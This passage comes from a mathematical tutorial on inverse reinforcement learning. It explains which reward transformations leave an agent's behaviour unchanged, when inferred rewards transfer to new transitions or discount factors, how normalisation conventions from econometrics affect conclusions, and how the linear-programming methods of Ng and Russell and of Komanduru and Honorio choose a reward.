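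*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse result, that any change other than shaping and positive scaling can lead to a suboptimal policy unless we assume more about the MDP. Since an MDP includes its reward, the result concerns general rules for changing rewards, and particular pairs of rewards can be exceptions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives such a pair. One reward pays 1 if action 1 in state 1 leads back to state 1, and 0.5 if it leads to state 2. The other swaps these two payments, and both pay nothing for anything else. Shaping and scaling cannot turn one into the other. Yet under both, a policy is better the more often it takes action 1 in state 1, with earlier occasions counting more, so they rank policies identically whatever the transitions.

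### Changes that are harmless in only one environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, add a change that moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the average fixed:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s') \qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

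$S'$-redistribution, or redistribution for short, changes the rewards for reaching different next states but keeps their average the same for each state and action. It leaves every action value unchanged at any discount factor, because the Bellman equation depends only on that average. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case is then equivalent to a reward of 2 for reaching state 1 and 0 for reaching state 2. If the environment changes so that the action leads to state 1 with probability 0.9, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 1.8. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a transition with probability zero.

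This last freedom explains what went wrong when we rewired the two-state example. Applying shaping with $\Phi=(1,0)$ to the state reward $(1,0)$ gives a reward of 0.5 for arriving in state 1. Shaping guarantees that this reward still predicts the agent's behaviour after the rewiring. A reward of 0.5 for *taking action 1* differs from it only on transitions that are impossible in the original environment, such as action 1 leading to state 2, and the rewiring makes exactly those transitions possible.

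If rewards can depend only on the state and action, not the next state, redistribution is no longer a separate change. The problem remains, because the shaping term must then use the average potential of the next state, $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Phi(s')$, which makes the reward depend on the old transitions. The reward for taking action 1 is of this kind.

Rewards in states that the agent never reaches can also change undetected if the observer sees only the agent's trajectories, not its full policy. A noisy agent eventually tries everything, so the only states it never reaches are those that no sequence of actions can reach from the start. An exactly optimal agent leaves far more states unvisited. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but not freely, because the agent would go there if doing so gave it a higher return. In the earlier example of an agent that starts in state 1 and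 stays there, the reward in state 2 could be as high as 10 per step, but only if the move from state 1 carried a penalty of at least 8.

Even an observer who knows an exactly optimal agent's whole policy cannot tell how large the penalties on its unused actions are. A noisy agent with $\lambda=0.5$ would reveal an extra charge of 50 for action 2 by almost never making a mistake it used to make 27% of the time. Skalse and colleagues describe all such changes with one condition. A reward $R'$ has the same optimal actions as $R$ exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

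$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\Psi(s')\big]\le\Psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under $R$ and for no others. Here $\Psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. The condition is the earlier formula for compatible rewards, with a strictly positive penalty on every suboptimal action.

### Classes of rewards and safe uses

Skalse and colleagues turn this catalogue into a test of whether a data source is good enough for a given purpose. They treat the source as a function $f$ that takes a reward and returns everything an observer would learn from unlimited data, such as the agent's policy. Two rewards belong to the same class if $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$. No amount of data from that source can distinguish them, so a sensible learning algorithm may return any reward in the true reward's class.

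They describe the intended use as a function too. It might take a reward and return its optimal policies, or a ranking of all policies. The use $g$ is safe if every reward in a class gives the same result:

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

In other words, each class of $f$ must fit inside a class of $g$. Processing the data therefore cannot reduce the ambiguity, because anything computed from $f(R)$ is at least as ambiguous as $f(R)$. Combining two sources can reduce it if each separates rewards that the other does not. For example, action values reveal shaping but not redistribution, while the total returns of individual episodes reveal redistribution but not every kind of shaping.

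Behaviour is an ambiguous source compared with some others. Suppose a person compares short fragments of behaviour and picks the better one with noise of the same exponential form. We ask this person to choose between a single transition and an empty fragment worth zero. The probability $p$ of choosing the transition satisfies

$$R(s,a,s')=\lambda\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so with known $\lambda$ these comparisons determine the reward on every possible transition exactly. Noise is essential here. Someone who never made mistakes would reveal only which fragment was better, not by how much.

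Unlike the compatible set, the framework requires the assumption that an exactly optimal agent takes every optimal action with positive probability in every state. Without it, the rewards do not fall into separate classes. The zero reward could produce the same behaviour as $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, yet $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ never produce the same behaviour. With the assumption, an agent that takes only action 1 must have $R(1)>R(2)$, and the zero reward shares a class only with the other degenerate rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding. It removes the best-known source of ambiguity by requiring an agent that is indifferent between optimal actions to take each of them with positive probability.

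Two noisy models are common in the literature. One is the entropy-regularised agent from earlier, also known as the maximum-causal-entropy agent. The other is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which applies the exponential rule to the ordinary optimal values, $\pi(a|s)\propto\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)$. It plans as if it will act perfectly from the next step on, whereas the entropy-regularised agent accounts for its future randomness. The two can behave differently under the same reward, but they have the same classes. In both models, the action probabilities fix the gaps between action values but leave one number per state, the potential, undetermined. The table applies when the observer knows the whole policy, the transitions, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, and the user applies the reward only in the original environment.

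| Behaviour | Rewards in one class differ by | Does it reveal scale? | Same optimal policies throughout a class? | Same ranking of all policies throughout a class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, using every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state | No | Yes | No, unless there is one state and two actions |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |
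| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Retraining in the same environment

If someone learns a reward from behaviour and uses it to train a new agent in the same environment, the ambiguity does no harm under any of the three models, because a perfect planner with any reward from the class will find a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Changing the start state is also harmless if the full policy is known.

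Planners are often imperfect, so the ranking of suboptimal policies matters too. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in one environment exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The noisy models narrow the reward down further than this, so even a planner that stops early compares policies correctly. The optimality model does not guarantee this. In the earlier three-state environment, $(1,0.9,0)$ and $(1,0,0.9)$ are in the same class, but a planner that fails to discover state 1 would settle in state 2 under the first reward and in state 3 under the second.

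### New transitions or a new discount factor

Changing the transitions can undo all of this. Skalse and colleagues prove that redistribution under the old transitions can give an action any average reward whatsoever under the new ones, wherever the two differ. The proof comes down to two linear equations. Take an action that leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and whose true reward is zero. In the new environment the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. We want payments $x$ and $y$ that look right in the old environment but average 10 in the new one:

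$$0.5x+0.5y=0,\qquad 0.6x+0.4y=10.$$

The solution is $x=50$, $y=-50$. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so a solution always exists.

If the new probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, the payments would have to be 500 and $-500$. Under the theorem, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can cause an arbitrarily large error because the rewards can be arbitrarily large. If no reward exceeds $M$ in size and two rewards have the same average in the old environment, their averages in the new one can differ by at most $2M$ times the total change in the action's transition probabilities. The theorem rules out only a guarantee based on the data alone, and an algorithm that is biased towards small rewards would not choose 500 and $-500$ without a reason.

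Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem for shaped rewards. Apply shaping to the state reward $(1,0)$ at $\gamma=0.5$ with $\Phi=(10,0)$. In state 1, the new reward is $-4$ for staying and $-9$ for moving to state 2. In state 2, it is 5 for moving to state 1 and 0 for staying. At $\gamma=0.5$ the shaped reward produces the same behaviour as $(1,0)$, whether or not that behaviour is noisy. At $\gamma=0.6$ the optimal policy under $(1,0)$ still takes action 1 everywhere, but the optimal policy under the shaped reward takes action 2 everywhere. The shaping terms cancel along a path only when their $\gamma$ matches the agent's. Here the mismatch of 0.1 leaves a penalty of $0.1\times10=1$ for each arrival in state 1, which outweighs the benefit of 0.6 from being there.

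In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) define a distance between two rewards. They remove shaping and redistribution from each reward, rescale what remains to length 1, and take half the Euclidean distance between the results. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically and reaches its maximum of 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. In a given environment, the worst-case loss from using one reward in place of the other, relative to the range of possible returns, is small if and only if the distance is small.

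If the transitions change for even one state-action pair, then for each of the three models and every policy the observer might see, the class contains two rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true when $\gamma$ changes, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state. Any guarantee of transfer must therefore come from further assumptions or further evidence, such as behaviour in several environments. These results concern the worst pair in each class, so they do not predict the error of a typical algorithm.

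### When the assumed model of behaviour is wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into a policy. Skalse and Abate drop this assumption. The agent uses one decision rule to turn its true reward $R^*$ into a policy, while the observer assumes a different rule and infers a reward that would produce the same policy under it. The assumed rule is robust if the inferred reward always has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ or, on a stricter standard, gives the same ranking of all policies. Their definition also requires that the assumed rule can produce every policy the agent might show, and that the inferred reward would meet the same standard if the agent did follow the assumed rule.

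The optimality model is not robust to any error. It assumes that the actions an agent uses are exactly the optimal ones, so a single habitual mistake becomes part of the inferred goal.

The Boltzmann-rational model is robust to much more misspecification under the looser standard. It recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the real agent takes every action with positive probability and, in every state, takes the optimal actions most often. The noise need not be exponential or have the assumed level. However, some maximum-causal-entropy agents fail this condition. Suppose such an agent with $\lambda=1$ chooses between two roads. One leads to a junction where both turns are worth 1, the other to a junction where one turn is worth 1.1 and the other $-100$. The agent values the first junction at $1+\log 2\approx1.69$, because it gets an entropy bonus for turning at random, and the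 second at about 1.1. It therefore usually takes the first road, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly concludes that this road is best, when the second is best under the true reward.

Under the stricter standard, both noisy models tolerate only an incorrect noise level $\lambda$. If the agent's noise level is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies in the same way. The noise level may also vary with the agent's reward. Any other departure from the assumed rule gives a wrong ranking of policies for some rewards.

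Errors about the environment are more serious. None of the three models is robust to incorrect transitions, or to an incorrect discount factor if actions matter in at least one state. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains when only approximate agreement is required. However small the error in $P$ or $\gamma$, the distance between the true and inferred rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them. The result covers any model in which redistribution (for errors in $P$) or shaping (for errors in $\gamma$) leaves behaviour unchanged, so modelling human noise more realistically would not avoid it. Skalse and Abate find the result for $\gamma$ surprising because researchers often choose a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and may have no way to check it afterwards. For people there may be no correct value, since a large body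 of research suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic than to the exponential form that all three models assume.

These negative results allow the reward to be any function of the state, action and next state. Restricting the rewards can remove the counterexamples. Skalse and Abate suggest that an incorrect discount factor $\gamma$ is harmless if only one transition has a non-zero reward, because $\gamma$ then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true in a deterministic environment, where the agent takes the shortest route to the rewarding transition, but it can fail in a stochastic one. If one route has a 50% chance of success and another is certain but takes two steps longer, the risky route is better when $\gamma^2<0.5$ and the safe one is better when $\gamma^2>0.5$.

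Finally, even if the model is correct, the observer's estimate of the policy will be slightly off because it comes from finite data. A small error in the policy leads to a small error in the reward only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour has this property, and both noisy models are continuous. The problem arises when the agent is nearly indifferent between actions. In the two-state example with $\lambda=0.5$, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.5025 under the reward $(0.01,0)$ and 0.4975 under $(0,0.01)$. These policies are almost the same, even though the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders.

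Skalse and Abate note that their proof relies on rewards close to zero, and suggest requiring a minimum size. The minimum has to apply to what is left of the reward after removing shaping and redistribution, not to the raw reward. The rewards $(100.01,100)$ and $(100,100.01)$ are large, but they produce the same two nearly identical policies.

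## Normalisation: choosing one reward from many

Anyone who wants to plan with an inferred reward has to choose one of the many that fit the data. A normalisation is a convention for making that choice. For example, if the lowest reward must be zero, an observer reports $(1,0)$ instead of $(5,4)$. The convention adds no information about what the agent wants.

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) works out which conclusions such a convention can affect in econometric models. As in Skalse and colleagues' test for safe uses, a quantity such as a market share or a change in welfare is identifiable only if it is the same for all rewards that cannot be distinguished using the data. If it differs between them, adopting a convention doesn't make it identifiable. As long as the convention keeps one reward from every class of indistinguishable rewards, it doesn't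 change whether the quantity is identifiable or, if it is, what its value is.

Percentage changes in value can mislead because they depend on the normalisation. In the two-state example, starting in state 1 is worth 1 more than starting in state 2 under both $(1,0)$ and $(5,4)$. That is a gain of 100% under $(1,0)$, from 1 to 2, but 11% under $(5,4)$, from 9 to 10. The same paper finds that welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare generally depend on the normalisation, whereas market shares do not.

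### Scale, bounds and constants

Dividing a reward by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, removes the freedom to rescale it by a positive number. It also excludes the zero reward, whose norm is 0. Komanduru and Honorio use a unit L1 norm when they define β-strict separability. This normalisation still allows constant rewards, such as $(0.5,0.5)$, which has norm 1.

Subtracting the average reward, or the lowest one, removes the freedom to add a constant. Either subtraction turns every constant reward into zero, so a rule that then fixes the scale excludes all constant rewards. The order of subtracting and scaling matters. Dividing $(5,4)$ by its $\ell_1$ norm gives $(5/9,4/9)$, in which state 1's reward is higher by only $1/9$, while $(1,0)$ already has norm 1 and a difference of 1. If we subtract the average first, both rewards become $(0.5,-0.5)$.

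Requiring every entry of the reward to lie between $-M$ and $M$ removes neither freedom by itself. The zero reward and many constant rewards satisfy the bound, and any reward that satisfies it still does when halved. The bound only limits the size of the compatible rewards, so that a search for the largest gap between actions has a maximum. The reward that attains this maximum reaches the bound, so $M$ sets its scale.

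Another way to fix the scale is to set one chosen entry to 1. This is riskier, because that entry might be zero or close to it. For example, the rewards $(1/m,1)$, rescaled to unit length, converge to $(0,1)$ as $m$ grows. Dividing by the first entry instead gives $(1,m)$, which diverges, and the limit $(0,1)$ cannot be rescaled this way because its first entry is zero. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* shows that the same choice in binary-choice models can change whether a sequence of estimates converges.

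### Ng and Russell's linear programme

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggest choosing the compatible reward that best separates the observed policy from others. With the vectors $F_{ai}$ from earlier and a penalty weight $w\ge0$, their programme is

$$\max_R\;\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{a\ne1} F_{ai}\cdot R \;-\; w\lVert R\rVert_1 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad F_{ai}\cdot R\ge0,\quad |R(i)|\le M.$$

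The constraints $F_{ai}\cdot R\ge0$ restrict the search to compatible rewards. The sum adds up the observed action's lead over the next-best action across states. The penalty favours sparse rewards, meaning those with few non-zero entries. The minimum and the absolute values are non-linear, but a standard reformulation replaces each with an extra variable and linear inequalities, so a linear-programming solver can solve the problem.

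In the two-state example, both states have $F=(1,-1)$, and the objective is

$$2\big(R(1)-R(2)\big)-w\big(|R(1)|+|R(2)|\big).$$

Raising $R(1)$ above zero by one unit gains 2 and costs $w$, and so does lowering $R(2)$ below zero. If $w<2$, both moves pay all the way to the bound, and the answer is $(M,-M)$, the largest gap allowed. If $w>2$, neither pays and the answer is zero. At exactly 2, every reward with $R(1)\ge0\ge R(2)$ within the bound ties. (These gaps leave out the factor $\gamma$ that cancelled in the derivation of $F_{ai}$. Measured in action values they would be half as large, and the threshold would be 1.)

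The jump from everything to nothing is partly an accident of having two states. In the three-state environment where the agent always goes to state 1, the objective is

$$3\big(R(1)-\max(R(2),R(3))\big)-w\lVert R\rVert_1.$$

Raising $R(1)$ still adds $w$ per unit to the penalty, but widening the gap by lowering the other rewards now means lowering both $R(2)$ and $R(3)$, which adds $2w$. The solution is $(M,-M,-M)$ for $w<1.5$, $(M,0,0)$ for $w$ between 1.5 and 3, and zero everywhere for $w$ above 3. Ng and Russell's penalty is meant to find sparse solutions like $(M,0,0)$. None of these solutions ranks state 2 against state 3, but a planner will treat the agent as indifferent between them.

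Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, give a formula for a weight at which zero becomes a solution. Let $J(R)$ be minus the summed gap. Each subgradient of $J$ at zero has a largest absolute entry, and the weight is the smallest of these (a subgradient generalises the slope to points where a function has a kink). In the two-state example the only subgradient is $(-2,2)$, so the weight is 2. They recommend searching for a weight just below this threshold, to get the simplest nonzero reward. The bound $M$ does not need to be tuned this way, since doubling $M$ doubles the answer. The shape of the bound does matter, because if we required rewards between 0 and $M$, the two-state answer for $w<2$ would be $(M,0)$.

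Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy matched the true optimal policy in 94% of states. Since the constraints make the observed policy optimal in every state, the other 6% are presumably ties that the planner broke differently. Ties can occur because the programme maximises a sum of gaps and can leave some of them at zero. The similarity score is harder to interpret because it depends on the normalisation. The reward $(1,-1)$ has a similarity of 0.71 with $(1,0)$ but only 0.11 with $(5,4)$, although all three give the same optimal behaviour.

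The programme cannot recover a useful reward for an agent that switches between conflicting goals. For the agent that alternates between two states, only constant rewards are compatible and the summed gap is always zero, so any positive penalty selects the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues split the record where the goal changes and infer a separate reward for each stretch from the states the agent visited during it. This requires the switching times, which they supplied in their example but an observer would usually have to estimate.

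Fixing the L1 norm at 1 and maximising the gap avoids the penalty weight, but can leave several rewards tied. In the two-state example, $R(1)-R(2)$ reaches its maximum of 1 at every reward on the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,-1)$. These rewards differ only by constants, so the choice among them is harmless, but which one the software returns depends on its algorithm. Requiring the lowest reward to be zero selects $(1,0)$.

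With more states, the candidate rewards in the programme differ by more than scale and constants, so choosing one means guessing about the agent. Rawat and Rust cite a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir that Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Using the method therefore means assuming that most rewards are near zero. That is plausible for a task with a single goal, but much less so for a driver who cares a little about many things.

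### Fixing the reward of a reference action

Econometricians instead choose a reference action in each state and treat its reward as known, usually zero, which removes the freedom to add potential shaping. Kang proves, following Magnac and Thesmar (2002), that a noisy agent's behaviour then determines every other reward, provided the observer knows the transitions, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$.

The proof also shows how to compute them. Let $V_\lambda(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_\lambda(s,a)/\lambda)$ be the smoothed value of state $s$. Taking logarithms of the policy formula gives

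$$Q_\lambda(s,a)=V_\lambda(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a|s).$$

Now take the reference action $b$, with known reward $g(s)$. Its action value is also $g(s)$ plus the discounted value of the next state, and equating the two expressions gives

$$V_\lambda(s)=g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(b|s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,b)\,V_\lambda(s').$$

Everything here except $V_\lambda$ is known. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of a fixed policy, with $g(s)-\lambda\log\pi(b|s)$ as the reward, so it has exactly one solution. The remaining rewards follow from

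$$R(s,a)=V_\lambda(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a|s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_\lambda(s').$$

A policy has $n(k-1)$ free probabilities, which matches the number of rewards left to find after fixing $n$ of the $nk$. But the agent must be noisy. If it were exactly optimal, fixing the rewards of a reference action would at most determine the potential, and the penalties on unused actions would stay unknown.

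The reference can be a known policy instead of a single action. Rawat and Rust report a condition due to van der Laan and colleagues, which requires only that this policy's expected reward be zero in every state. We could also set $V_\lambda$ to zero everywhere, which gives $R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and we can compute it without knowing the transitions, but it is only the policy on a logarithmic scale.

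The convention is easiest to defend when the reference action ends the process. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. Stopping has zero reward and leads to a final state with zero value, so the value reduces to $V_\lambda(s)=-\lambda\log\pi(\text{stop}|s)$. With $\lambda=1$, a chapter after which 5% of readers stop has a value of 3.0, and one after which 20% stop has a value of 1.6. The convention still assumes that whatever readers do after stopping is equally attractive at every point in the story.

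### What a wrong reference action does

The noisy two-state agent with $\lambda=0.5$ chooses action 1 with probability 0.73 in both states. Its true reward is $(1,0)$, meaning 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, whichever action it takes. Suppose an observer wrongly assumes that the reward for action 2 is always zero. The agent takes action 2 equally often in both states, so the observer's equation gives both states the same value. The inferred reward is therefore 0.5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 in both states.

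This is the third observer's reward from the rewiring example. It fits the agent's current behaviour exactly, but after the rewiring it still predicts action 1 with probability 0.73, while the agent would choose it with probability 0.27. An observer who assumed that action 2 gives a reward of 5 in state 1 and 4 in state 2 would also be wrong, but would infer $(5,4)$ and predict the agent's behaviour correctly in both environments.

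In general, let $e$ list how much the true reward of the reference action exceeds the assumed one in each state, and let $P_b$ be the transition matrix of that action. The inferred reward of action $a$ then falls short of the true one by

$$(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_b)^{-1}e.$$

If the mistake is the same in every state, this expression equals that constant and is harmless. Otherwise the mistake affects the other actions in a way that depends on the current transitions.

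*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) works through this for farmers who choose each year between corn and soybeans. Setting the payoff of soybeans to zero changes the inferred payoff of corn to

$$\big(R_{\text{corn}}-R_{\text{soy}}\big)-\gamma\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected effect on next year's soybean payoff of planting soybeans instead of corn this year. Suppose corn earns 10 more than soybeans this year, soybeans earn 4 less after soybeans than after corn, and $\gamma=0.9$. The inferred payoff of corn is $10+3.6=13.6$. Someone who reads this as corn's advantage in the current season overstates it by 3.6, which is really a benefit to next year's soybeans.

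Kang calls the reference-action assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", whereas Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang's description is right within one environment, because every noisy policy fits some reward that satisfies the assumption, so it rules out no behaviour. When the transitions change, rewards that explained the original behaviour equally well predict different behaviour, and Rawat and Rust's warning applies because the observer now needs the assumption to be true. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore computes policy values under the normalised true reward only when the researcher knows that the true reward satisfies the normalisation.

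Economists have found the same problem in applied work. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of models of competing firms, reports that researchers commonly set one of three components of a firm's payoff to zero. It cites Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), who found important biases when the resulting model is used to predict the effects of changing transition probabilities or the discount factor.

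### Questions that do not depend on the choice

Many practical questions involve no change to the transitions or the discount factor, and for some of them the normalisation makes no difference. The clearest case is predicting how an agent will respond when a known payment, such as a subsidy, is added to some of the rewards. If two reward functions differ by potential shaping, they still differ by the same shaping after we add the payment to both, so they predict the same response.

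For instance, suppose we pay the two-state agent 0.5 each time it takes action 2. Under the mistaken reward, both actions now pay 0.5, so the observer predicts an even split. Under the true reward, the payment cancels action 1's advantage of 0.5, so the agent does split evenly. The observer has to know $\lambda$ in the units of the payment, but doesn't need the right reference action. For a given starting state, the subsidy also raises the value by the same amount under both rewards, because shaping shifts the values with and without the subsidy equally.

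Halving the reward for action 1 is different because the effect depends on the original reward. The mistaken reward predicts the same choice frequencies in both states, but the true agent's frequencies would differ between them, because taking action 1 would lose it 0.5 in state 1 and nothing in state 2.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) give general conditions for telling such cases apart. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, their framework covers almost all such questions in applied work with single-agent models. The same economists had shown earlier that the reassuring result for added payments does not hold in games with several agents. This makes sense because a player's rivals are part of its environment, so a subsidy that changes the rivals' behaviour also changes the transitions the player faces.

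When an answer depends on the normalisation, a researcher can report the range of answers across all compatible rewards. Alternatively, the researcher can replace the convention with evidence from additional data, as Kalouptsidi did in a 2014 study of bulk shipping.

### Using behaviour known to be worse

Changing the model of behaviour can exclude most degenerate rewards, as with the entropy-regularised agent. In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) replace the entropy bonus with any strongly convex penalty on the agent's action probabilities. Each reward still has exactly one optimal policy, so a constant reward cannot explain every agent. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains, and the argument helps only if the agent really behaves this way.

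Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, still assume that the expert is optimal or nearly so, but add examples of worse behaviour. They estimate the compatible set from recorded trajectories, with rewards between $-1$ and 1. They then choose the reward in that set for which the expert's expected return most exceeds that of a policy known to be worse, such as one that acts uniformly at random.

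In the two-state example, with rewards that depend only on the state, the expert starts in state 1 and spends all its discounted time there. A random agent that also starts in state 1 spends 75% of its discounted time there and 25% in state 2. The difference is therefore $0.25\,(R(1)-R(2))$, and the method selects $(1,-1)$, the same reward that Ng and Russell's programme selects with $M=1$ and a small penalty.

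The choice of comparison matters more with three states. If the worse agent only moves between states 1 and 2, the objective does not depend on $R(3)$. The reward $(1,-1,1)$ then maximises the objective, even though it makes going to state 3 as good as what the expert does. Using a random policy as the comparison avoids this particular tie because it visits every state.

People can also supply comparisons between trajectories. If an evaluator judges one trajectory better than another by at least some $\delta>0$, we can require its total reward to exceed the other's by at least $\delta$, which excludes the zero reward. If the trajectories are equally long, this also excludes all constant rewards. Unlike a normalisation, a comparison gives information about what the person wants, and it can be wrong. Evaluators sometimes contradict themselves, and minimising the disagreement with contradictory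 judgements can produce the zero reward again, so Kim and colleagues allow some slack.

They tested the methods in random environments with 10 states and two actions, where the true rewards were 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. Over 200 runs at each sample size, their linear programmes generally had lower error than a maximum-likelihood method. Adding comparisons reduced the error further, and graded judgements helped more than simple preferences. They measured error as the distance between optimal behaviour under the inferred reward and under the true one, in the environment that produced the data. The results therefore support the method for choosing a usable reward in that environment, but don't show whether the reward would transfer to another.

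## Separability: requiring a margin over other actions

Even after normalisation, an observer may end up with a reward under which the observed action only ties with another. Komanduru and Honorio avoid this by assuming a margin. They call a problem β-strictly separable if, for some $\beta>0$, there is a state-only reward $R^*$ with

$$\lVert R^*\rVert_1=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{ai}\cdot R^*\ge\beta \quad\text{for every state } i \text{ and every action } a\ne1.$$

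As before, $F_{ai}$ lists the extra discounted visits to each state that the agent gains by not deviating to action $a$ in state $i$. (These products leave out a factor of $\gamma$, so the margin in action values is $\gamma\beta$.)

Requiring the reward to have unit norm makes β meaningful. In the two-state example, the reward $(0.01,0)$ puts the observed action ahead by 0.01. Multiplying the reward by 1,000 raises the lead to 10 without changing the agent's behaviour, so any positive margin could be made arbitrarily large if the norm were not fixed. Under the unit-norm constraint, the largest margin in this example is 1, which the reward $(1,0)$ achieves.

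The zero reward has no margin, and neither does any constant reward, because $F_{ai}\cdot c\mathbf{1}=0$. Other degenerate rewards have no margin either, because they are by definition orthogonal to every $F_{ai}$. Requiring a margin also excludes rewards with partial ties, such as $(1,1,0)$ for the agent that always goes to state 1 in the three-state environment.

Separability is a property of the environment and the policy, and the agent's own reward may have a much smaller margin. If the two-state agent's true reward is $(5,4)$, its margin at unit norm is $1/9$. The agent might also be indifferent and take action 1 out of habit. In both cases the problem still has $\beta=1$, because the definition requires only that some reward achieve the margin.

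### How demanding the assumption is

Some problems have no margin. The agent that alternates between two states is one example, since only constant rewards explain its behaviour. Another is any environment with a state where all actions have the same effect, such as a goal that the agent can never leave. In such a state $F_{ai}=0$, so no reward can produce a positive product. Komanduru and Honorio rule out such states, but in practice an observer could drop the inequalities for those states, since the agent's choice there has no consequences.

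A NeurIPS reviewer of Komanduru and Honorio's paper asked how strong the separability assumption is and how much they lose by considering only separable problems. They lose very little for random environments with two actions. Let $x_i=P_1(i)-P_2(i)$ be the difference between the two actions' transition rows in state $i$. Since $F_{2i}\cdot R=x_i\cdot V$ with $V=(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$, the problem is separable exactly when some $V$ satisfies $x_i\cdot V>0$ for every state $i$.

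The entries of each $x_i$ sum to zero, so the $n$ vectors lie in an $(n-1)$-dimensional space and satisfy a linear relation $\sum_i c_i x_i=0$. If all the $c_i$ have the same sign, the products $x_i\cdot V$ cannot all be positive, because their weighted sum is zero. If the signs are mixed, some $V$ makes all the products positive. When both actions' rows are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, swapping the actions in state $i$ flips the sign of $x_i$ and hence of $c_i$, so all $2^n$ sign patterns are equally likely. Only the two patterns in which all the signs agree fail, so the probability of failure is $2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 16 for five states and 1 in 512 for ten.

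With more actions there are $n(k-1)$ vectors but no more dimensions, and failures become more common. Even when a problem is separable, β can be so small that the assumption is of little practical use.

### The smallest reward with a gap of one

Komanduru and Honorio fix the gap and minimise the size of the reward:

$$\min_R\;\lVert R\rVert_1 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat F_{ai}\cdot R\ge1 \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a\ne1.$$

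The hat marks quantities that the observer computes from estimated transition probabilities. If the estimates are exact, dividing the solution by its norm gives a unit-norm reward with the largest possible margin, and that margin is 1 divided by the solution's norm. The programme is a form of support vector machine, a method that maximises the gap between two groups of points, here the vectors $\hat F_{ai}$ and the origin.

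Ng and Russell's programme adds up the gaps and only requires each of them to be non-negative. It can therefore give up the margin in one state to gain more in others. Consider an environment with three states and two actions:

- Action 1 leads from every state to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability.
- Action 2 leads from states 1 and 3 to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. From state 2 it leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25.

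The agent always takes action 1. Because action 1 has the same effect in every state, a single deviation changes only the next state's probabilities. So $F_{2i}$ is the difference between the two rows, which is $(0.5,-0.5,0)$ in states 1 and 3 and $(-0.25,0,0.25)$ in state 2.

With rewards between $-1$ and 1 and a small penalty, Ng and Russell's programme returns $(1,-1,1)$. The gap is 1 in states 1 and 3 but zero in state 2. Komanduru and Honorio's programme returns $(0,-2,4)$, which has a gap of 1 in every state. The norm of this reward is 6, so $\beta=1/6$.

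Suppose these probabilities are estimates. Action 1 actually leads to state 2 with probability 0.01 and to state 1 with probability only 0.49, but the observer's sample contains no transition to state 2 under action 1. The true vectors are $(0.49,-0.49,0)$ and $(-0.26,0.01,0.25)$. Under the reward $(1,-1,1)$, the gap in state 2 is $-0.02$, so the observed policy is not optimal. Under the reward $(0,-2,4)$, all the gaps are 0.98.

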